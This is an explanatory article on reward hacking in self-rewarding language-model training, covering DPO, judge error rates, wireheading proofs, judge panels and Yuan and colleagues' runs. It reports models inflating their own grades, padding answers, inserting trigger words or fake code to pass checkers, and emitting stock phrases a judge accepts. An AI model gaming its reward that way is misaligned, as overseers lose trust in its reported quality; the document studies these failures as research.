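# Reward hacking when a language model is trained on its own judgments

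## How a model trains on its own scores, and what counts as reward hacking

A large language model first learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents. Developers then train it to follow instructions and give answers people find useful. Much of this later training uses a *reward*, a number or ranking that marks some answers as better than others. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a second network (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and the language model is trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

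In self-rewarding training, a language model writes answers, scores them, and then trains with those scores as the reward, so that it produces more of what it scored highly. The model is called the *policy* when it writes, which is the reinforcement-learning term for whatever picks the actions, and the *judge* when it scores. The known danger is reward hacking, in which the scores go up but the answers do not get better.

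The most obvious reason to want the loop anyway is price. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, puts the price of one human preference label at a dollar or more as of 2026, sometimes above ten dollars, and that of a judgment from a strong language model at less than a cent. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, also pointed out that RLHF freezes the reward model before the policy starts to train, so the rewards stay at the level the human labels reached, however good the policy becomes. They used one set of weights (the numbers that training adjusts) for both answering and scoring. Scoring an answer is itself an instruction to follow, so a model that gets better at following instructions might also get better at scoring. In their own runs, the model improved at both.

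Many tasks have no answer key. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, start from cases where the right answer is uncertain or too expensive to obtain. A model's opinion is then the only signal that is easy to get, though not a strong one. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, ranks the signals that can drive self-improvement from most to least reliable as formal proof checkers, running code against tests, learned judges, and a model's own confidence and self-consistency. Self-rewarding training relies on the last two.

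### One prompt through one round

For example, given the prompt "Why does bread go stale faster in the refrigerator?", the policy samples four answers, with some randomness so that they differ. The same model then receives each answer along with a scoring instruction. Under the instruction that Yuan and colleagues used, the model writes a short justification and then awards up to five points, one each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. Scores vary between tries, so the model scores each answer three times and the program averages the three scores. The scores below are invented.

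| Answer | Three scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A: two correct sentences about starch crystallizing in the cold | 4, 3, 4 | 3.67 |
| B: the same explanation, then three paragraphs of storage tips | 5, 4, 5 | 4.67 |
| C: blames mold, which is wrong | 2, 3, 2 | 2.33 |
| D: says the refrigerator dries the bread out | 3, 4, 3 | 3.33 |

The program keeps B, which has the highest average score, and C, which has the lowest, and discards A and D. B becomes the chosen answer and C the rejected one, and together with the prompt they form a *preference pair*. If the two averages had been equal, the program would have discarded the whole prompt.

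The pair then goes into direct preference optimization (DPO), a method from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, that makes chosen answers more likely relative to rejected ones without a separate reward model. Let $g(a)$ measure how much likelier training has made an answer $a$ to the prompt, as the logarithm of a ratio of two probabilities. For a chosen answer $c$ and a rejected answer $r$, training lowers this loss:

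$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(c) - g(r)\,]\big), \qquad g(a) = \log\frac{p_{\text{new}}(a)}{p_{\text{old}}(a)}$$

Here $p_{\text{new}}$ is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, and $p_{\text{old}}$ is the probability under a reference model, usually a copy from before the update. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the loss keeps the model near the reference. Yuan and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1. At the start the two models are identical, so the bracket is zero and the loss is about 0.69. If, after some updates, B is twice as likely as under the reference and C is half as likely, the bracket is about 1.39 and the loss drops to about 0.63.

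The scores do not appear in that formula. DPO uses only the fact that B beat C, and a win by a tenth of a point would have produced the same pair. A judge that adds half a point to every score therefore changes no pairs and does no harm in this round. Rafailov and colleagues prove the general version: two reward functions that differ only by an amount fixed for each prompt imply the same preferences and the same best policy. Inflated scores start to matter when the inflation favors some kinds of answer over others, or when scores reach the top of the scale.

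The bread example already shows uneven generosity. B beats C on correctness, but it is also padded, and it beat the equally correct A on padding alone. DPO raises the probability of the whole response B, including the storage tips that pad it. Averaging three scores reduces noise but doesn't correct a bias such as the preference for padding. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while AI feedback has low noise and high bias. Having less noise but more bias is worrying in a process that repeats thousands of times and keeps whatever scores best.

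After training on a few thousand such pairs, the updated model takes over both roles and the next round begins. Yuan and colleagues label the models M1, M2 and M3. M1 writes and scores the 3,964 pairs that train M2, and M2 writes and scores the 6,942 pairs that train M3. Before the loop began, M1 had trained on 3,200 human-written examples and on 1,630 examples of judging that the researchers had filtered for agreement with human rankings. A separate fixed model wrote the new prompts.

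Other versions change the details. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) samples seven answers and scores each one eleven times. It also uses the same model as a *meta-judge*, which picks the better of two of its own judgments. This produces preference pairs of judgments, so the model trains directly on judging as well as on answering. Rentschler and Roberts use neither pairs nor rounds. They ask the judge "Is the answer correct?" and use the log-probability of "Yes" as the reward, then subtract the average reward over a group of answers to the same prompt. If four answers get "Yes" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.5, training makes the first three more likely and the last one less likely.

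Whether the update also covers the text of the judgment makes a large difference. In the basic loop, the update covers only the answers, and the judge changes as a side effect because the same weights produce both answers and judgments. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) built a setup in which the model writes an answer and then a grade, the grade is the reward, and the update strengthens both. The model can then increase its reward most directly by writing a higher grade. They class this as *wireheading*, meaning interference with the measurement itself, and treat it as a special case of reward hacking.

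### What counts as a hack

Definitions of reward hacking differ in strictness. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) cites a formal definition that requires true performance to fall as the policy optimizes an imperfect proxy for it. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser one, in which the policy raises its score without improving the answers, or even while making them worse. The looser definition fits self-rewarding training better, because a loop that uses up its training budget without improving quality has also failed. For a model that grades itself, reward hacking is therefore a rise in the self-assigned score without a matching rise in independently measured quality.

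The words "matching" and "independently" in that definition are imprecise. "Matching" has no exact meaning when one scale runs to five points and the other is a percentage of correct answers. A rise in self-scores from 3.5 to 4.7 clearly counts as reward hacking if accuracy stays at 60 percent, but people can disagree if accuracy rises to 66 percent. Independence is a matter of degree. An answer key is independent of the judge, and human raters mostly are, but a second language model may share the judge's preferences. Yuan and colleagues raised this concern about their own results, some of which came from benchmarks that GPT-4 graded, and they left open whether reward hacking could occur in their framework.

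The scale problem disappears when the judge accepts or rejects answers to questions with known solutions. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 40 right, and the judge accepts 70 answers, 38 of them correct and 32 wrong. The *judge–truth gap* is the share accepted minus the share correct, here 30 percentage points. The *false-positive rate* is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, here 32 out of 60, or 53 percent. Both measures are useful because wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers cancel out in the gap. If the judge instead accepted 25 of the correct answers and 15 of the wrong ones, the gap would be zero even though the judge accepted a quarter of the wrong answers. Africa and Ting use a measure similar to the gap, the average self-grade minus average accuracy. A model may also overrate itself before any training, so a change in these measures during training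 is better evidence of hacking than their level.

*Score inflation* is the general term for a rise in judge scores without a matching rise in quality. One of several things that can cause it is *length drift*, in which answers grow longer because the judge favors long ones. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) describes a run with a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, as judge, in which the policy learned to write implausibly long turns and repeat details of the conversation back. When the researchers added a reward term for length, other exploits appeared instead. Length drift alone is weak evidence of reward hacking, since a longer answer is sometimes a better one.

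In *self-praise*, the model writes in its answer that the answer is correct. Rentschler and Roberts found solutions padded with lines such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer." Some exploits fit neither description. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) reports that models trained directly on a self-verification signal inserted stray non-English tokens into English stories, which someone designing a length penalty would be unlikely to look for.

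*Saturation* means that nearly all answers get the top score. At that point even uniform generosity does damage. If all four bread answers average 5, there is no pair to train on, and the model learns nothing from the prompt. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* lists this among the limitations of its method, as scores crept toward the maximum until further progress became hard to detect. Saturation can also occur without hacking, when all the answers deserve a 5, and the judge's scores alone cannot distinguish the two cases.

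*Collapse* means a lasting loss during training, and the term is clear only when it specifies what was lost. Accuracy can collapse, so that the model gets fewer questions right. Variety can collapse, so that sampled answers become nearly identical or fill up with repeated phrases. *Rubric Curriculum RL* measured the repeated phrases and got a score of 11.5 for the starting model, 13.6 after training with a comparison method, and 7.5 after training with its own method. The usable reward signal can also collapse, through saturation or because the answers have become too alike to rank. Collapse doesn't prove that anything gamed a judge. Chen and colleagues describe a coding run in which accuracy rose and then crashed, sometimes to near zero, although the reward came from a genuine check of the code.

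Studies often report only one or two of these quantities. Answer length and win rates do not show the false-positive rate, and accuracy may not show that all the answers now read the same.

### Five things "the model judges itself" can mean

The phrase covers several arrangements, and even papers about self-judging often compare against a judge that is not the same model.

1. **The current weights.** The judge changes with every update to the policy. Rentschler and Roberts call this live self-evaluation. *Self-Evolving Deep Research via Joint Generation and Evaluation* (2026) does something similar for a system that writes research reports: one set of parameters plays both writer and evaluator, and the evaluator role earns a reward of its own.
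2. **The previous round's weights.** This is the scheme of Yuan and colleagues, with M1 judging for M2 and M2 for M3.
3. **A frozen copy of the starting model.** Policy and judge begin identical and drift apart as the policy trains.
4. **Another model of the same family**, such as a smaller or older release from the same developer, which probably shares much of its training data.
5. **A model of another family**, from a different developer.

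Rentschler and Roberts tried all of these except the previous round's weights. Their policy was Qwen3-4B-Base, and its judges included its own current weights, its own frozen starting copy, the older Qwen2.5-1.5B, and models from the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. Experiments are needed to show which arrangement is safest, but there is reason to expect a difference. Chen and colleagues note that when the writer and judge share weights, their biases correlate, so a wrong answer that fits those biases gets a good score.

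A *live judge* has weights that change along with the policy's. A *frozen judge* keeps the same weights throughout training, even if it began as a copy of the policy. Round-based training falls between the two, because the judge is frozen within each round but live over a whole run, with a delay of one round. M2 trains on scores that M1 has already produced, so nothing M2 learns in that round can affect them. M2 then becomes the judge, and any leniency it learned affects the next round's scores from the start.

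Whether the judge is frozen or live changes what a rising score can mean. A frozen judge cannot become more lenient, so if its scores rise, the answers have either improved or become better at getting high scores from that judge. With a live judge, the answers, the judge, or both might have changed. Researchers can separate these causes by keeping a copy of the judge from the start of training and having it score the later answers as well, which takes little extra compute.

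## What theory predicts about a model that grades itself

The simplest theoretical result covers a model that writes an answer, then writes a grade, and receives that grade as its reward. Africa and Ting prove that under three conditions the best way to earn reward is to write the top grade every time.

They use a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent that acts step by step and sees the true state of the world only through observations. The reward depends on the observations alone. An ordinary action changes the observations by changing the state, as when a better summary earns a better score. A wireheading action changes the observation directly. With rewards between 0 and 1, the conditions are:

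- the wireheading action always earns a reward of 1;
- every ordinary action earns, on average, at most some amount $r_{\text{task}}$ that is below 1;
- the wireheading action is available in every state.

The proof compares two plans. The agent counts a reward $t$ steps ahead at $\gamma^t$ of its value, where $\gamma$ is at least 0 and below 1. Wireheading at every step is worth $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = 1/(1-\gamma)$, and nothing can beat that, because no single reward exceeds 1. Doing honest work once and then following the best possible plan is worth at most $r_{\text{task}} + \gamma/(1-\gamma)$. The difference is

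$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \left(r_{\text{task}} + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right) = 1 - r_{\text{task}} > 0.$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $r_{\text{task}} = 0.8$, one plan is worth 10 and the other at most 9.8. The discount cancels when we compare them, so the advantage doesn't depend on how much the agent values the future.

The proof follows almost directly from its conditions, so what matters is when they hold. If the model writes its grade as text, it can always wirehead by writing the top grade. The condition on honest work holds on average for a model that makes mistakes and grades them honestly, but it fails on prompts where the answer deserves full marks, because the honest grade is already the top grade and wireheading gains nothing.

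The lemma also describes the optimal policy, which training may never reach. Training reinforces only what the model produces, so a model that never wrote a top grade would never learn to write one. Many methods also penalize the policy for moving away from the starting model. With a penalty of weight $\beta$, the best policy multiplies the starting probability of each output by $e^{g/\beta}$, where $g$ is the grade, and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose the starting model writes 1.0 on a tenth of its attempts and 0.5 on the rest. With $\beta = 0.1$, the share of top grades rises to about 94 percent, but with $\beta = 1$ it rises only to about 15 percent. A strong enough penalty can therefore prevent most of the grade inflation.

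The lemma also does not predict that answers get worse. Any answer earns a reward of 1 if a top grade follows, so at the optimum the reward does not depend on the answer's quality. This is consistent with Africa and Ting's experiments, where one of the two models stayed moderately accurate at arithmetic while inflating its grades.

### When the grades only sort the answers

The lemma depends on training that reinforces the grade itself. Africa and Ting's update for an answer $y$ and grade $g$ to a prompt $x$ has the form

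$$(g - b)\,\nabla\big[\log p(y \mid x) + \log p(g \mid x, y)\big],$$

where $b$ is a running average of recent rewards and $\nabla$ is the direction in which to change the weights. The second logarithm is the probability of writing that grade. Whenever the grade is above average, the update makes the same grade more likely next time. Once nearly every grade is 1, $g - b$ is close to zero, and the answers stop receiving any signal too.

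Self-rewarding training with preference pairs lacks that second term. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a model sample four answers to each question and paired an answer that the model accepted as judge with one that it rejected. DPO then trained the model on the answers alone. No action in this setup sets the grade. The nearest equivalent, which exists for some judges, is an answer that gets top marks whatever its quality. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes a run in which 94 percent of the outputs became the bare phrase "Thought Process:" because the judge accepted it.

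Without such a master key, the judge's errors can do harm only by changing how answers rank. Equal leniency toward every answer cancels out in the comparison, so a worse answer wins only if the judge's bias in its favor is larger than the gap in quality. For example, an answer that is 0.4 points worse wins if the judge gives it 0.6 extra points for style. The same cancellation happens in methods that compare each answer with the average of its group. Gupta and Joshi point out that subtracting the group average removes a constant false-positive rate from the signal but does not restore the signal strength lost to the errors.

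The cancellation fails at the top of the scale, where scores are capped. If two answers are worth 3.5 and 4.5 on a five-point scale, a judge that adds one point to each scores them 4.5 and 5, which preserves their order. A judge that adds 1.5 points scores both 5, so they no longer form a preference pair.

### How far the pass rate can run ahead of accuracy

For tasks with correct answers, Zhou derives how large the damage can look. Let $a$ be the policy's accuracy, $f$ the judge's false-positive rate and $m$ its false-negative rate, the share of correct answers that it rejects. The judge accepts a fraction $1-m$ of the correct answers and a fraction $f$ of the wrong ones, so its pass rate is $a(1-m) + (1-a)f$. Subtracting the accuracy leaves the judge–truth gap:

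$$\text{gap} = (1-a)\,f - a\,m \;\le\; 1-a.$$

The inequality holds because $f$ cannot exceed 1 and $m$ cannot be negative.

Suppose 20 out of 100 answers are correct. The judge accepts 95 percent of the correct answers (19) and 65 percent of the wrong ones (52), so the pass rate is 71 percent and the gap between pass rate and accuracy is 51 percentage points. Training then makes the wrong answers more convincing, and the judge accepts 90 percent of them (72). The pass rate rises to 91 percent and the gap to 71 points, out of a possible 80, although the model still gets only 20 answers right.

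Zhou calls the bound falsifiable, which is only partly true. When accuracy and pass rate are measured on the same answers at the same time, the bound follows from arithmetic and no experiment could violate it. It can fail only when accuracy before training is used to set the ceiling, because this assumes that training leaves accuracy roughly unchanged. That assumption held in Zhou's main runs, but if accuracy had halved from 20 to 10 percent, the gap could have reached 90 points.

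A small gap is also weak evidence that the judge is sound. At 90 percent accuracy, the same rise in the false-positive rate from 0.65 to 0.90 widens the gap by only 2.5 points, because there are few wrong answers left for the judge to accept. A routine evaluation might miss a change that small.

The make-up of the preference pairs explains why the false-positive rate should rise, which the identity does not. Before training in the example, 52 of the 71 accepted answers are wrong, and so are 28 of the 29 rejected ones. If the program pairs accepted and rejected answers at random, about 71 percent of the pairs rank one wrong answer above another. DPO can learn from such a pair only what makes an error acceptable to this judge. Another 26 percent rank a correct answer above a wrong one, and fewer than 3 percent do the reverse. These pairs push the model toward correctness overall, but they are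 a minority of the data.

### A judge that works out its own answer

The ceiling changes when the judge solves the problem itself and accepts a candidate only if the two final answers match exactly. Such a judge can accept a wrong answer only by arriving at the same wrong answer, so it must itself be wrong. Zhou's bound follows:

$$f \le 1 - \text{solve accuracy},$$

where solve accuracy is the judge's accuracy on the problems that the policy got wrong. A judge that solves 93 percent of those problems accepts at most 7 percent of the wrong answers. With the policy at 20 percent accuracy, the gap cannot exceed 5.6 points. The real figure should be lower still, because two solvers who both go wrong often go wrong differently.

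The ceiling on the false-positive rate holds even if the judge sees the candidate, provided the judge's own answer does not depend on it. This condition can be tested, because a rate above the ceiling shows that the candidate influenced the judge's answer. Zhou measured a false-positive rate of 0.719, against a ceiling of 0.07, for a judge instructed to solve the problem before scoring. An excess of $\Delta$ over the ceiling implies that the judge's answer carries at least $2\Delta^2$ nats of information about the candidate, which is about 1.2 bits here. This calculation assumes that the judge solved the problem and then compared answers, but it may have skipped the solving.

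The bound has two practical limits. It needs final answers that can be matched exactly, which rules out essays and summaries. It also depends on the judge's accuracy *on the problems the policy got wrong*, and if the same weights answer and judge with similar effort, the judge will probably fail on many of those problems too. A judge that solves a tenth of them has a ceiling of 0.90, which is hardly any protection. Zhou's experiment avoided this because the policy had to answer in a format that suppressed its reasoning and got about 20 percent right, while the same model solved 93 percent of the problems as judge. An ordinary self-rewarding run may have no such gap in accuracy between the two roles.

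### Why adding judges may not help

If one judge is unreliable, the natural remedy is to ask several. Zhou argues that this fails when all of them respond to the same thing. Let $s$ stand for how plausible a wrong answer looks, and let $q_i(s)$ be the probability that judge $i$ accepts it. The argument assumes that no judge becomes less likely to accept an answer as $s$ rises, and that once $s$ is fixed the judges err independently. For a panel that accepts only unanimously, the false-positive rate is then

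$$\mathbb{E}\big[q_1(s)\,q_2(s)\cdots q_N(s)\big] \;\ge\; f_1 f_2 \cdots f_N,$$

where $f_i$ is the false-positive rate of judge $i$ on its own. The panel does no better than judges with unrelated errors would.

Suppose that half of the wrong answers look clumsy and half look convincing, and each of three judges accepts clumsy ones with probability 0.3 and convincing ones with probability 0.9. Each judge alone has a false-positive rate of 0.6. All three accept 38 percent of the wrong answers, compared with 22 percent if their errors were unrelated. If training then removes the clumsy errors, all three accept 73 percent of the remaining wrong answers, even though the judges have not changed.

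Zhou extends the result to every voting rule in which an extra vote to accept can never turn acceptance into rejection, and in which a unanimous vote to accept leads to acceptance. Majority and weighted voting qualify. Under these rules, the panel's acceptance probability approaches 1 wherever every judge's does.

"Cannot escape" is strictly true only for errors that every judge almost always accepts. In the example, the judges accept even the most convincing errors with probability 0.9, so requiring ten of them to agree would let through only 35 percent of those errors. It would also reject 40 percent of the correct answers if each judge accepts those with probability 0.95. The assumption of one shared signal could also fail, if a judge from another model family tends to reject answers for the same features that lead the others to accept them. The available measurements suggest a good deal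 of overlap, though. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judges provided about as much information as two independent votes.

### The case for improvement

A model could still get better by grading itself. In the example above, pairs that favor the correct answer outnumber pairs that favor the wrong one by about ten to one. The optimistic theory starts from that kind of imbalance.

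The theory's central quantity is the *generation–verification gap*, which is how much better a model is at picking out a good answer than at producing one. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) defines generation accuracy as the chance that a single sampled answer is right, and verification accuracy as the chance that the answer the verifier selects from several is right. The gap is positive when verification accuracy is higher. *Mind the Gap* (2024) names three key factors in self-improvement. Two of them are that the model's answers must vary, since a judge can't choose between identical answers, and that the judge's preferences must be informative.

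A simple version follows from the rates already in use. Keep only the accepted answers and 19 of 71 are correct, or 27 percent, up from 20. In general the gain is

$$\frac{a(1-a)\,J}{\text{pass rate}}, \qquad J = (1-m) - f,$$

where $J$ is the acceptance rate for correct answers minus the acceptance rate for wrong ones. A biased judge fits into this framework without trouble, because its bias shows up as a small or negative gap. But the gap describes one model at one moment. A positive value before training does not guarantee one after it.

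Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, turn $J$ into a forecast for the whole of training. They study group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of answers to one prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If $p$ is the probability of a wrong answer, $\eta$ the learning rate and $\sigma$ the spread of the rewards, then in the simplest version of their model

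$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2.$$

Every factor except $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ decides the outcome. If $J$ is above zero, errors die out, however noisy the judge. Noise does slow training, which needs roughly twice as many steps at $J = 0.5$ as it would without noise. If $J$ is below zero, errors take over. In experiments on Python problems with randomly corrupted rewards, the direction of learning reversed at $J = 0$, as the equation predicts. The prediction holds only if the model sometimes gets the answer right, because otherwise there are no correct answers to reinforce.

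On this account, the judge in the worked example should lead the model to perfect accuracy, because $J$ starts at 0.30 and is still positive, at 0.05, at the end. Zhou's judge started with a $J$ of about 0.31, but accuracy stayed flat. Two rounds of training may have been too few to show an improvement. A more likely explanation is that the theory wrongly assumes the judge accepts every wrong answer with the same probability.

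Split the wrong answers in the example into two groups, with invented numbers that keep the average false-positive rate at 0.65:

| Answers | Share at the start | Probability that the judge accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20% | 0.95 |
| Clumsy and wrong | 70% | 0.60 |
| Convincing and wrong | 10% | 1.00 |

Each group now grows or shrinks according to its acceptance rate, using the exponential rule that Rad and colleagues connect with a penalized form of GRPO. Accuracy first climbs from 20 to about 52 percent as the clumsy errors disappear. It then falls toward zero, because the judge accepts convincing errors slightly more often than correct answers, and only correct answers are left for those errors to displace. The pass rate rises throughout. Accuracy peaks exactly when the average false-positive rate reaches 0.95 and $J$ reaches zero. The equation therefore gives the right direction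 at each moment, and Rad and colleagues do allow the error rates to drift, but a forecast based only on the initial value of $J$ fails. The judge in this example is frozen, so the reversal doesn't require a judge that becomes more lenient.

Something close to this happens in practice. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on decimal arithmetic, using an exact checker to which they had deliberately added errors. Moderate random errors only delayed learning. When the checker accepted any answer containing the trigger word "Certainly", the models put the word in front of mostly sound reasoning, and accuracy stalled below its normal level. When the trigger was "python", they wrote fake code with made-up output, and accuracy fell almost to zero. The outcome depended mainly on how often the trigger appeared before training and on whether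 answers containing it tended to be better or worse than average.

The initial error rate predicted the final result poorly. A checker that accepted near misses on both sides of the true value led to a plateau. One that accepted them on only one side made fewer errors at the start but led to a worse final result. These were simple program faults rather than a language model's preferences, but they break the random-error assumption in the same way. Gupta and Joshi list the lack of a theory of such exploitable errors under group-based training as the largest gap in the field.

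### What the convergence guarantees cover

Two other lines of work prove that repeated training settles down, and they differ in where it settles.

*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) allows for a biased judge. In its setup, a linear regression model generates data and refits on the points that a verifier accepts. The verifier has its own estimate, $\theta_c$, of the true parameters and accepts points close enough to what $\theta_c$ implies. Early rounds can reduce the error, because filtering removes random noise. Over many rounds, with enough accepted data in each, the model converges to $\theta_c$, even if $\theta_c is wrong$. A stricter verifier makes the model converge faster, but to the same $\theta_c$.

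The theorem assumes a fixed, external verifier, and linear regression is very different from a language model. Its logic is still instructive for self-grading. If the verifier's estimate is the model's own starting estimate, the process returns to that estimate. Lasting improvement requires a judge closer to the truth than the policy is, which is the generation–verification gap again.

The guarantees that address self-rewarding models by name come from Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*. The reward in their analysis is not a written score. It is the log-probability that the current model gives to an answer, so the model earns more for saying what it was already likely to say. Let $y^*$ be the single most likely answer under the model at a given stage. After $T$ rounds with $n$ examples each, the chance that the final model $\pi_T$ gives its own favorite answer a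 probability of at most $1-\delta$ is bounded, up to constants and logarithmic factors, by

$$\frac{1}{\gamma\,\delta\sqrt{nc}}\left[\,1 + \sqrt{c\,\kappa_0}\;q^{(T-1)/2}\right], \qquad q = \frac{1}{1+\sqrt{nc}}.$$

Here $\gamma$ is the smallest lead of the favorite answer over the runner-up, on a logarithmic scale. The constant $c$ is the lowest probability that the model gives its favorite answer on any prompt in any round. The starting model enters through $\kappa_0$, the average of one divided by the probability of its favorite answer, which is large when the model is unsure. The contribution of $\kappa_0$ shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, which Fu and colleagues take as the reason that repeated self-rewarding overcomes a poor start.

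The bound defines success as the model becoming confident in its favorite answer, whether or not that answer is correct. The ideal update in each round raises every probability to some power above one and rescales. Suppose a model gives 40 percent to a wrong answer and 30 percent to each of two others, one of them right. If each round squares the probabilities and rescales them, four rounds take the wrong answer to 98 percent, which counts as success under the theorem. The guarantee therefore doesn't protect against systematic bias.

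The assumptions are also stronger than they look, because they include much of the stability that the theorem is meant to explain. The model class must contain the ideal update, and both $c$ and $\gamma$ must stay above zero throughout training. Since $c$ also covers the starting model, $\kappa_0$ is at most $1/c$. The term that shrinks exponentially is therefore never larger than the term next to it, so extra rounds improve the bound by at most a factor of two.

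The theory still accurately describes *sharpening*, in which training concentrates probability on answers the model already favored. Sharpening helps when the favorite answer is usually right. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) reports that methods built on such internal rewards improve at first and later collapse, once the model's confidence no longer matches the correctness of its answers. Researchers dispute whether longer training can also give a model abilities it lacked, and *Phantom Gains* (2026) cites published arguments on both sides.

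*An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) argues that a model cannot, on average, gain information about a task by training on its own outputs with no fresh human data, no feedback from an environment and no fixed outside reference. In such a closed loop, everything in the next model derives from the current model and chance. Accuracy can still rise, because a model may contain information that its typical answers don't reflect. The paper also gives an example of such a loop getting worse. A judge had to infer its own grading criteria during training, and its judgments deteriorated even though the answers it was judging stayed the same. Freezing the judge prevents that drift, but a frozen copy of the starting model adds no information about the task beyond what the starting model already contained.

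## What the first self-rewarding and meta-rewarding runs recorded

Two studies from 2024 established self-rewarding training as a method. The researchers wanted to show that a model could improve by grading itself, and they did not look for reward hacking. The studies' evidence of it comes from measurements of other things, such as answer length and the distribution of the judge's scores.

In the earlier study, Yuan and colleagues trained Llama 2 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. They count three iterations, but only the last two, from M1 to M2 and from M2 to M3, used the model's own scores.

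### How much outside help the first loop had

The judge's training examples in this run came from Open Assistant, a public dataset of human-written answers ranked by people. Yuan and colleagues had a model score the ranked answers and kept only the judgments that put them in the human order. Before training on these examples, the model matched the human ranking on 65.1 percent of pairs in a held-out set. After it, M1 matched on 78.7 percent, and the later models M2 and M3 matched on 80.4 and 81.7 percent. The judge improved during the loop, but more than four fifths of the total gain came from the human-filtered examples.

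The model's agreement with people also depended on the wording of the scoring instruction. It agreed with them on 65.1 percent of pairs when the instruction added up five separate points, but on only 26.6 percent with an older instruction that described five levels of quality and asked for one of them.

Yuan and colleagues also tried the loop without the judging examples. The model then often failed to give a score in the required format, and when it did, the score was typically 4. The scores had effectively saturated at 4 points instead of 5. With so many ties, the two rounds yielded only 541 and 429 preference pairs, compared with several thousand per round in the main run. The answers still improved, but by much less.

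A third outside influence was Claude 2, a model from Anthropic, which Yuan and colleagues used to decide when to stop each round. They saved a copy of the model in training every 200 steps and had Claude 2 compare its answers with those of the previous copy. An exploit that fooled the self-judge but not Claude 2 might have ended the round early. The run is therefore weak evidence of how a loop behaves without an outside judge.

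The agreement figures are also limited because the held-out answers were written by people. During training, the judge ranked four answers from the model itself, and these got longer and less like the test set as the run went on. High scores were a poor guide even on the human answers. Of the answers to which M3 gave a perfect 5, people had ranked 43.2 percent first for their prompt, compared with about 35 percent expected by chance. That may help explain another failed variant, in which Yuan and colleagues trained the model to imitate 11,254 answers that had scored 5. The resulting model won 29 percent of comparisons with a baseline trained only on the human-written examples, and lost 30 percent. In this run, the useful information came mostly from comparing a better answer with a worse one, and very little came from the top score.

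### Win rates doubled and answers more than doubled in length

The main result was a win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 805 instructions. For each instruction, GPT-4 compares the tested model's answer with GPT-4 Turbo's, and the win rate is the share of comparisons the tested model wins.

| Measure | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 win rate | 9.94% | 15.38% | 20.44% |
| Average answer length on AlpacaEval, in characters | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
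| MT-Bench score out of 10, also graded by GPT-4 | 6.78 | 7.01 | 7.25 |
| Judge's agreement with human rankings of pairs | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Grade-school math problems (GSM8K) | 60.27% | 59.29% | 57.70% |
| Factual questions (Natural Questions) | 35.48% | 33.07% | 31.86% |
| Harder science questions (ARC-Challenge) | 57.51% | 54.51% | 53.13% |

The fifth point in the scoring instruction was for answers "without extraneous information", but answers grew 42 percent longer in the first self-judged round and 64 percent longer in the second. Yuan and colleagues noted that length might have contributed to the win rates.

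Length very probably raised M3's win rate, because GPT-4 tends to rate long answers higher. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, measured this effect by running the benchmark on the same models with instructions to be either as concise or as detailed as possible. GPT-4 Turbo won 22.9 percent of comparisons with its own standard answers when it was concise and 64.3 percent when it was verbose. Claude 2.1 rose from 9.2 to 24.4 percent without any training, a larger gain than the one from M1 to M3. Weaker models gained less, with GPT-3.5 Turbo rising from 7.4 to 12.8 percent and Alpaca 7B only from 2.0 to 2.9. Length seems to help mainly when a model has more content to add, so no fixed discount would correct M3's win rate for length.

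Dubois and colleagues proposed a correction that later studies adopted. They fit a regression to GPT-4's past choices, in which the probability that the tested model wins on instruction $x$ is

$$\sigma\!\left(\theta + \phi\,\tanh\frac{\Delta}{s} + \psi\,\gamma_x\right).$$

$\theta$ is the model's general advantage over the baseline, $\Delta$ is the difference in length between the two answers, $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference, and $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of the instruction. The coefficients $\phi$ and $\psi$ weight length and difficulty for this model, and $\sigma$ is the same function as in the DPO loss. The hyperbolic tangent flattens out, so each extra paragraph adds less than the one before. Deleting the middle term gives the *length-controlled win rate*. If $\theta = -0.5$, $\phi = 0.8$, the instruction is of average difficulty ($\gamma_x = 0$), and the model's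 answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the model wins 53 percent of the time before the correction and 38 percent after it.

The correction raised the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98, but it doesn't completely remove the effect of length. GPT-4 Turbo's corrected win rate still rose from 41.9 percent with concise answers to 51.6 percent with verbose ones. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), a follow-up by Yuan and some of the same colleagues, reports that one small model's corrected win rate ranged from 23 to 29 percent depending only on the length requested.

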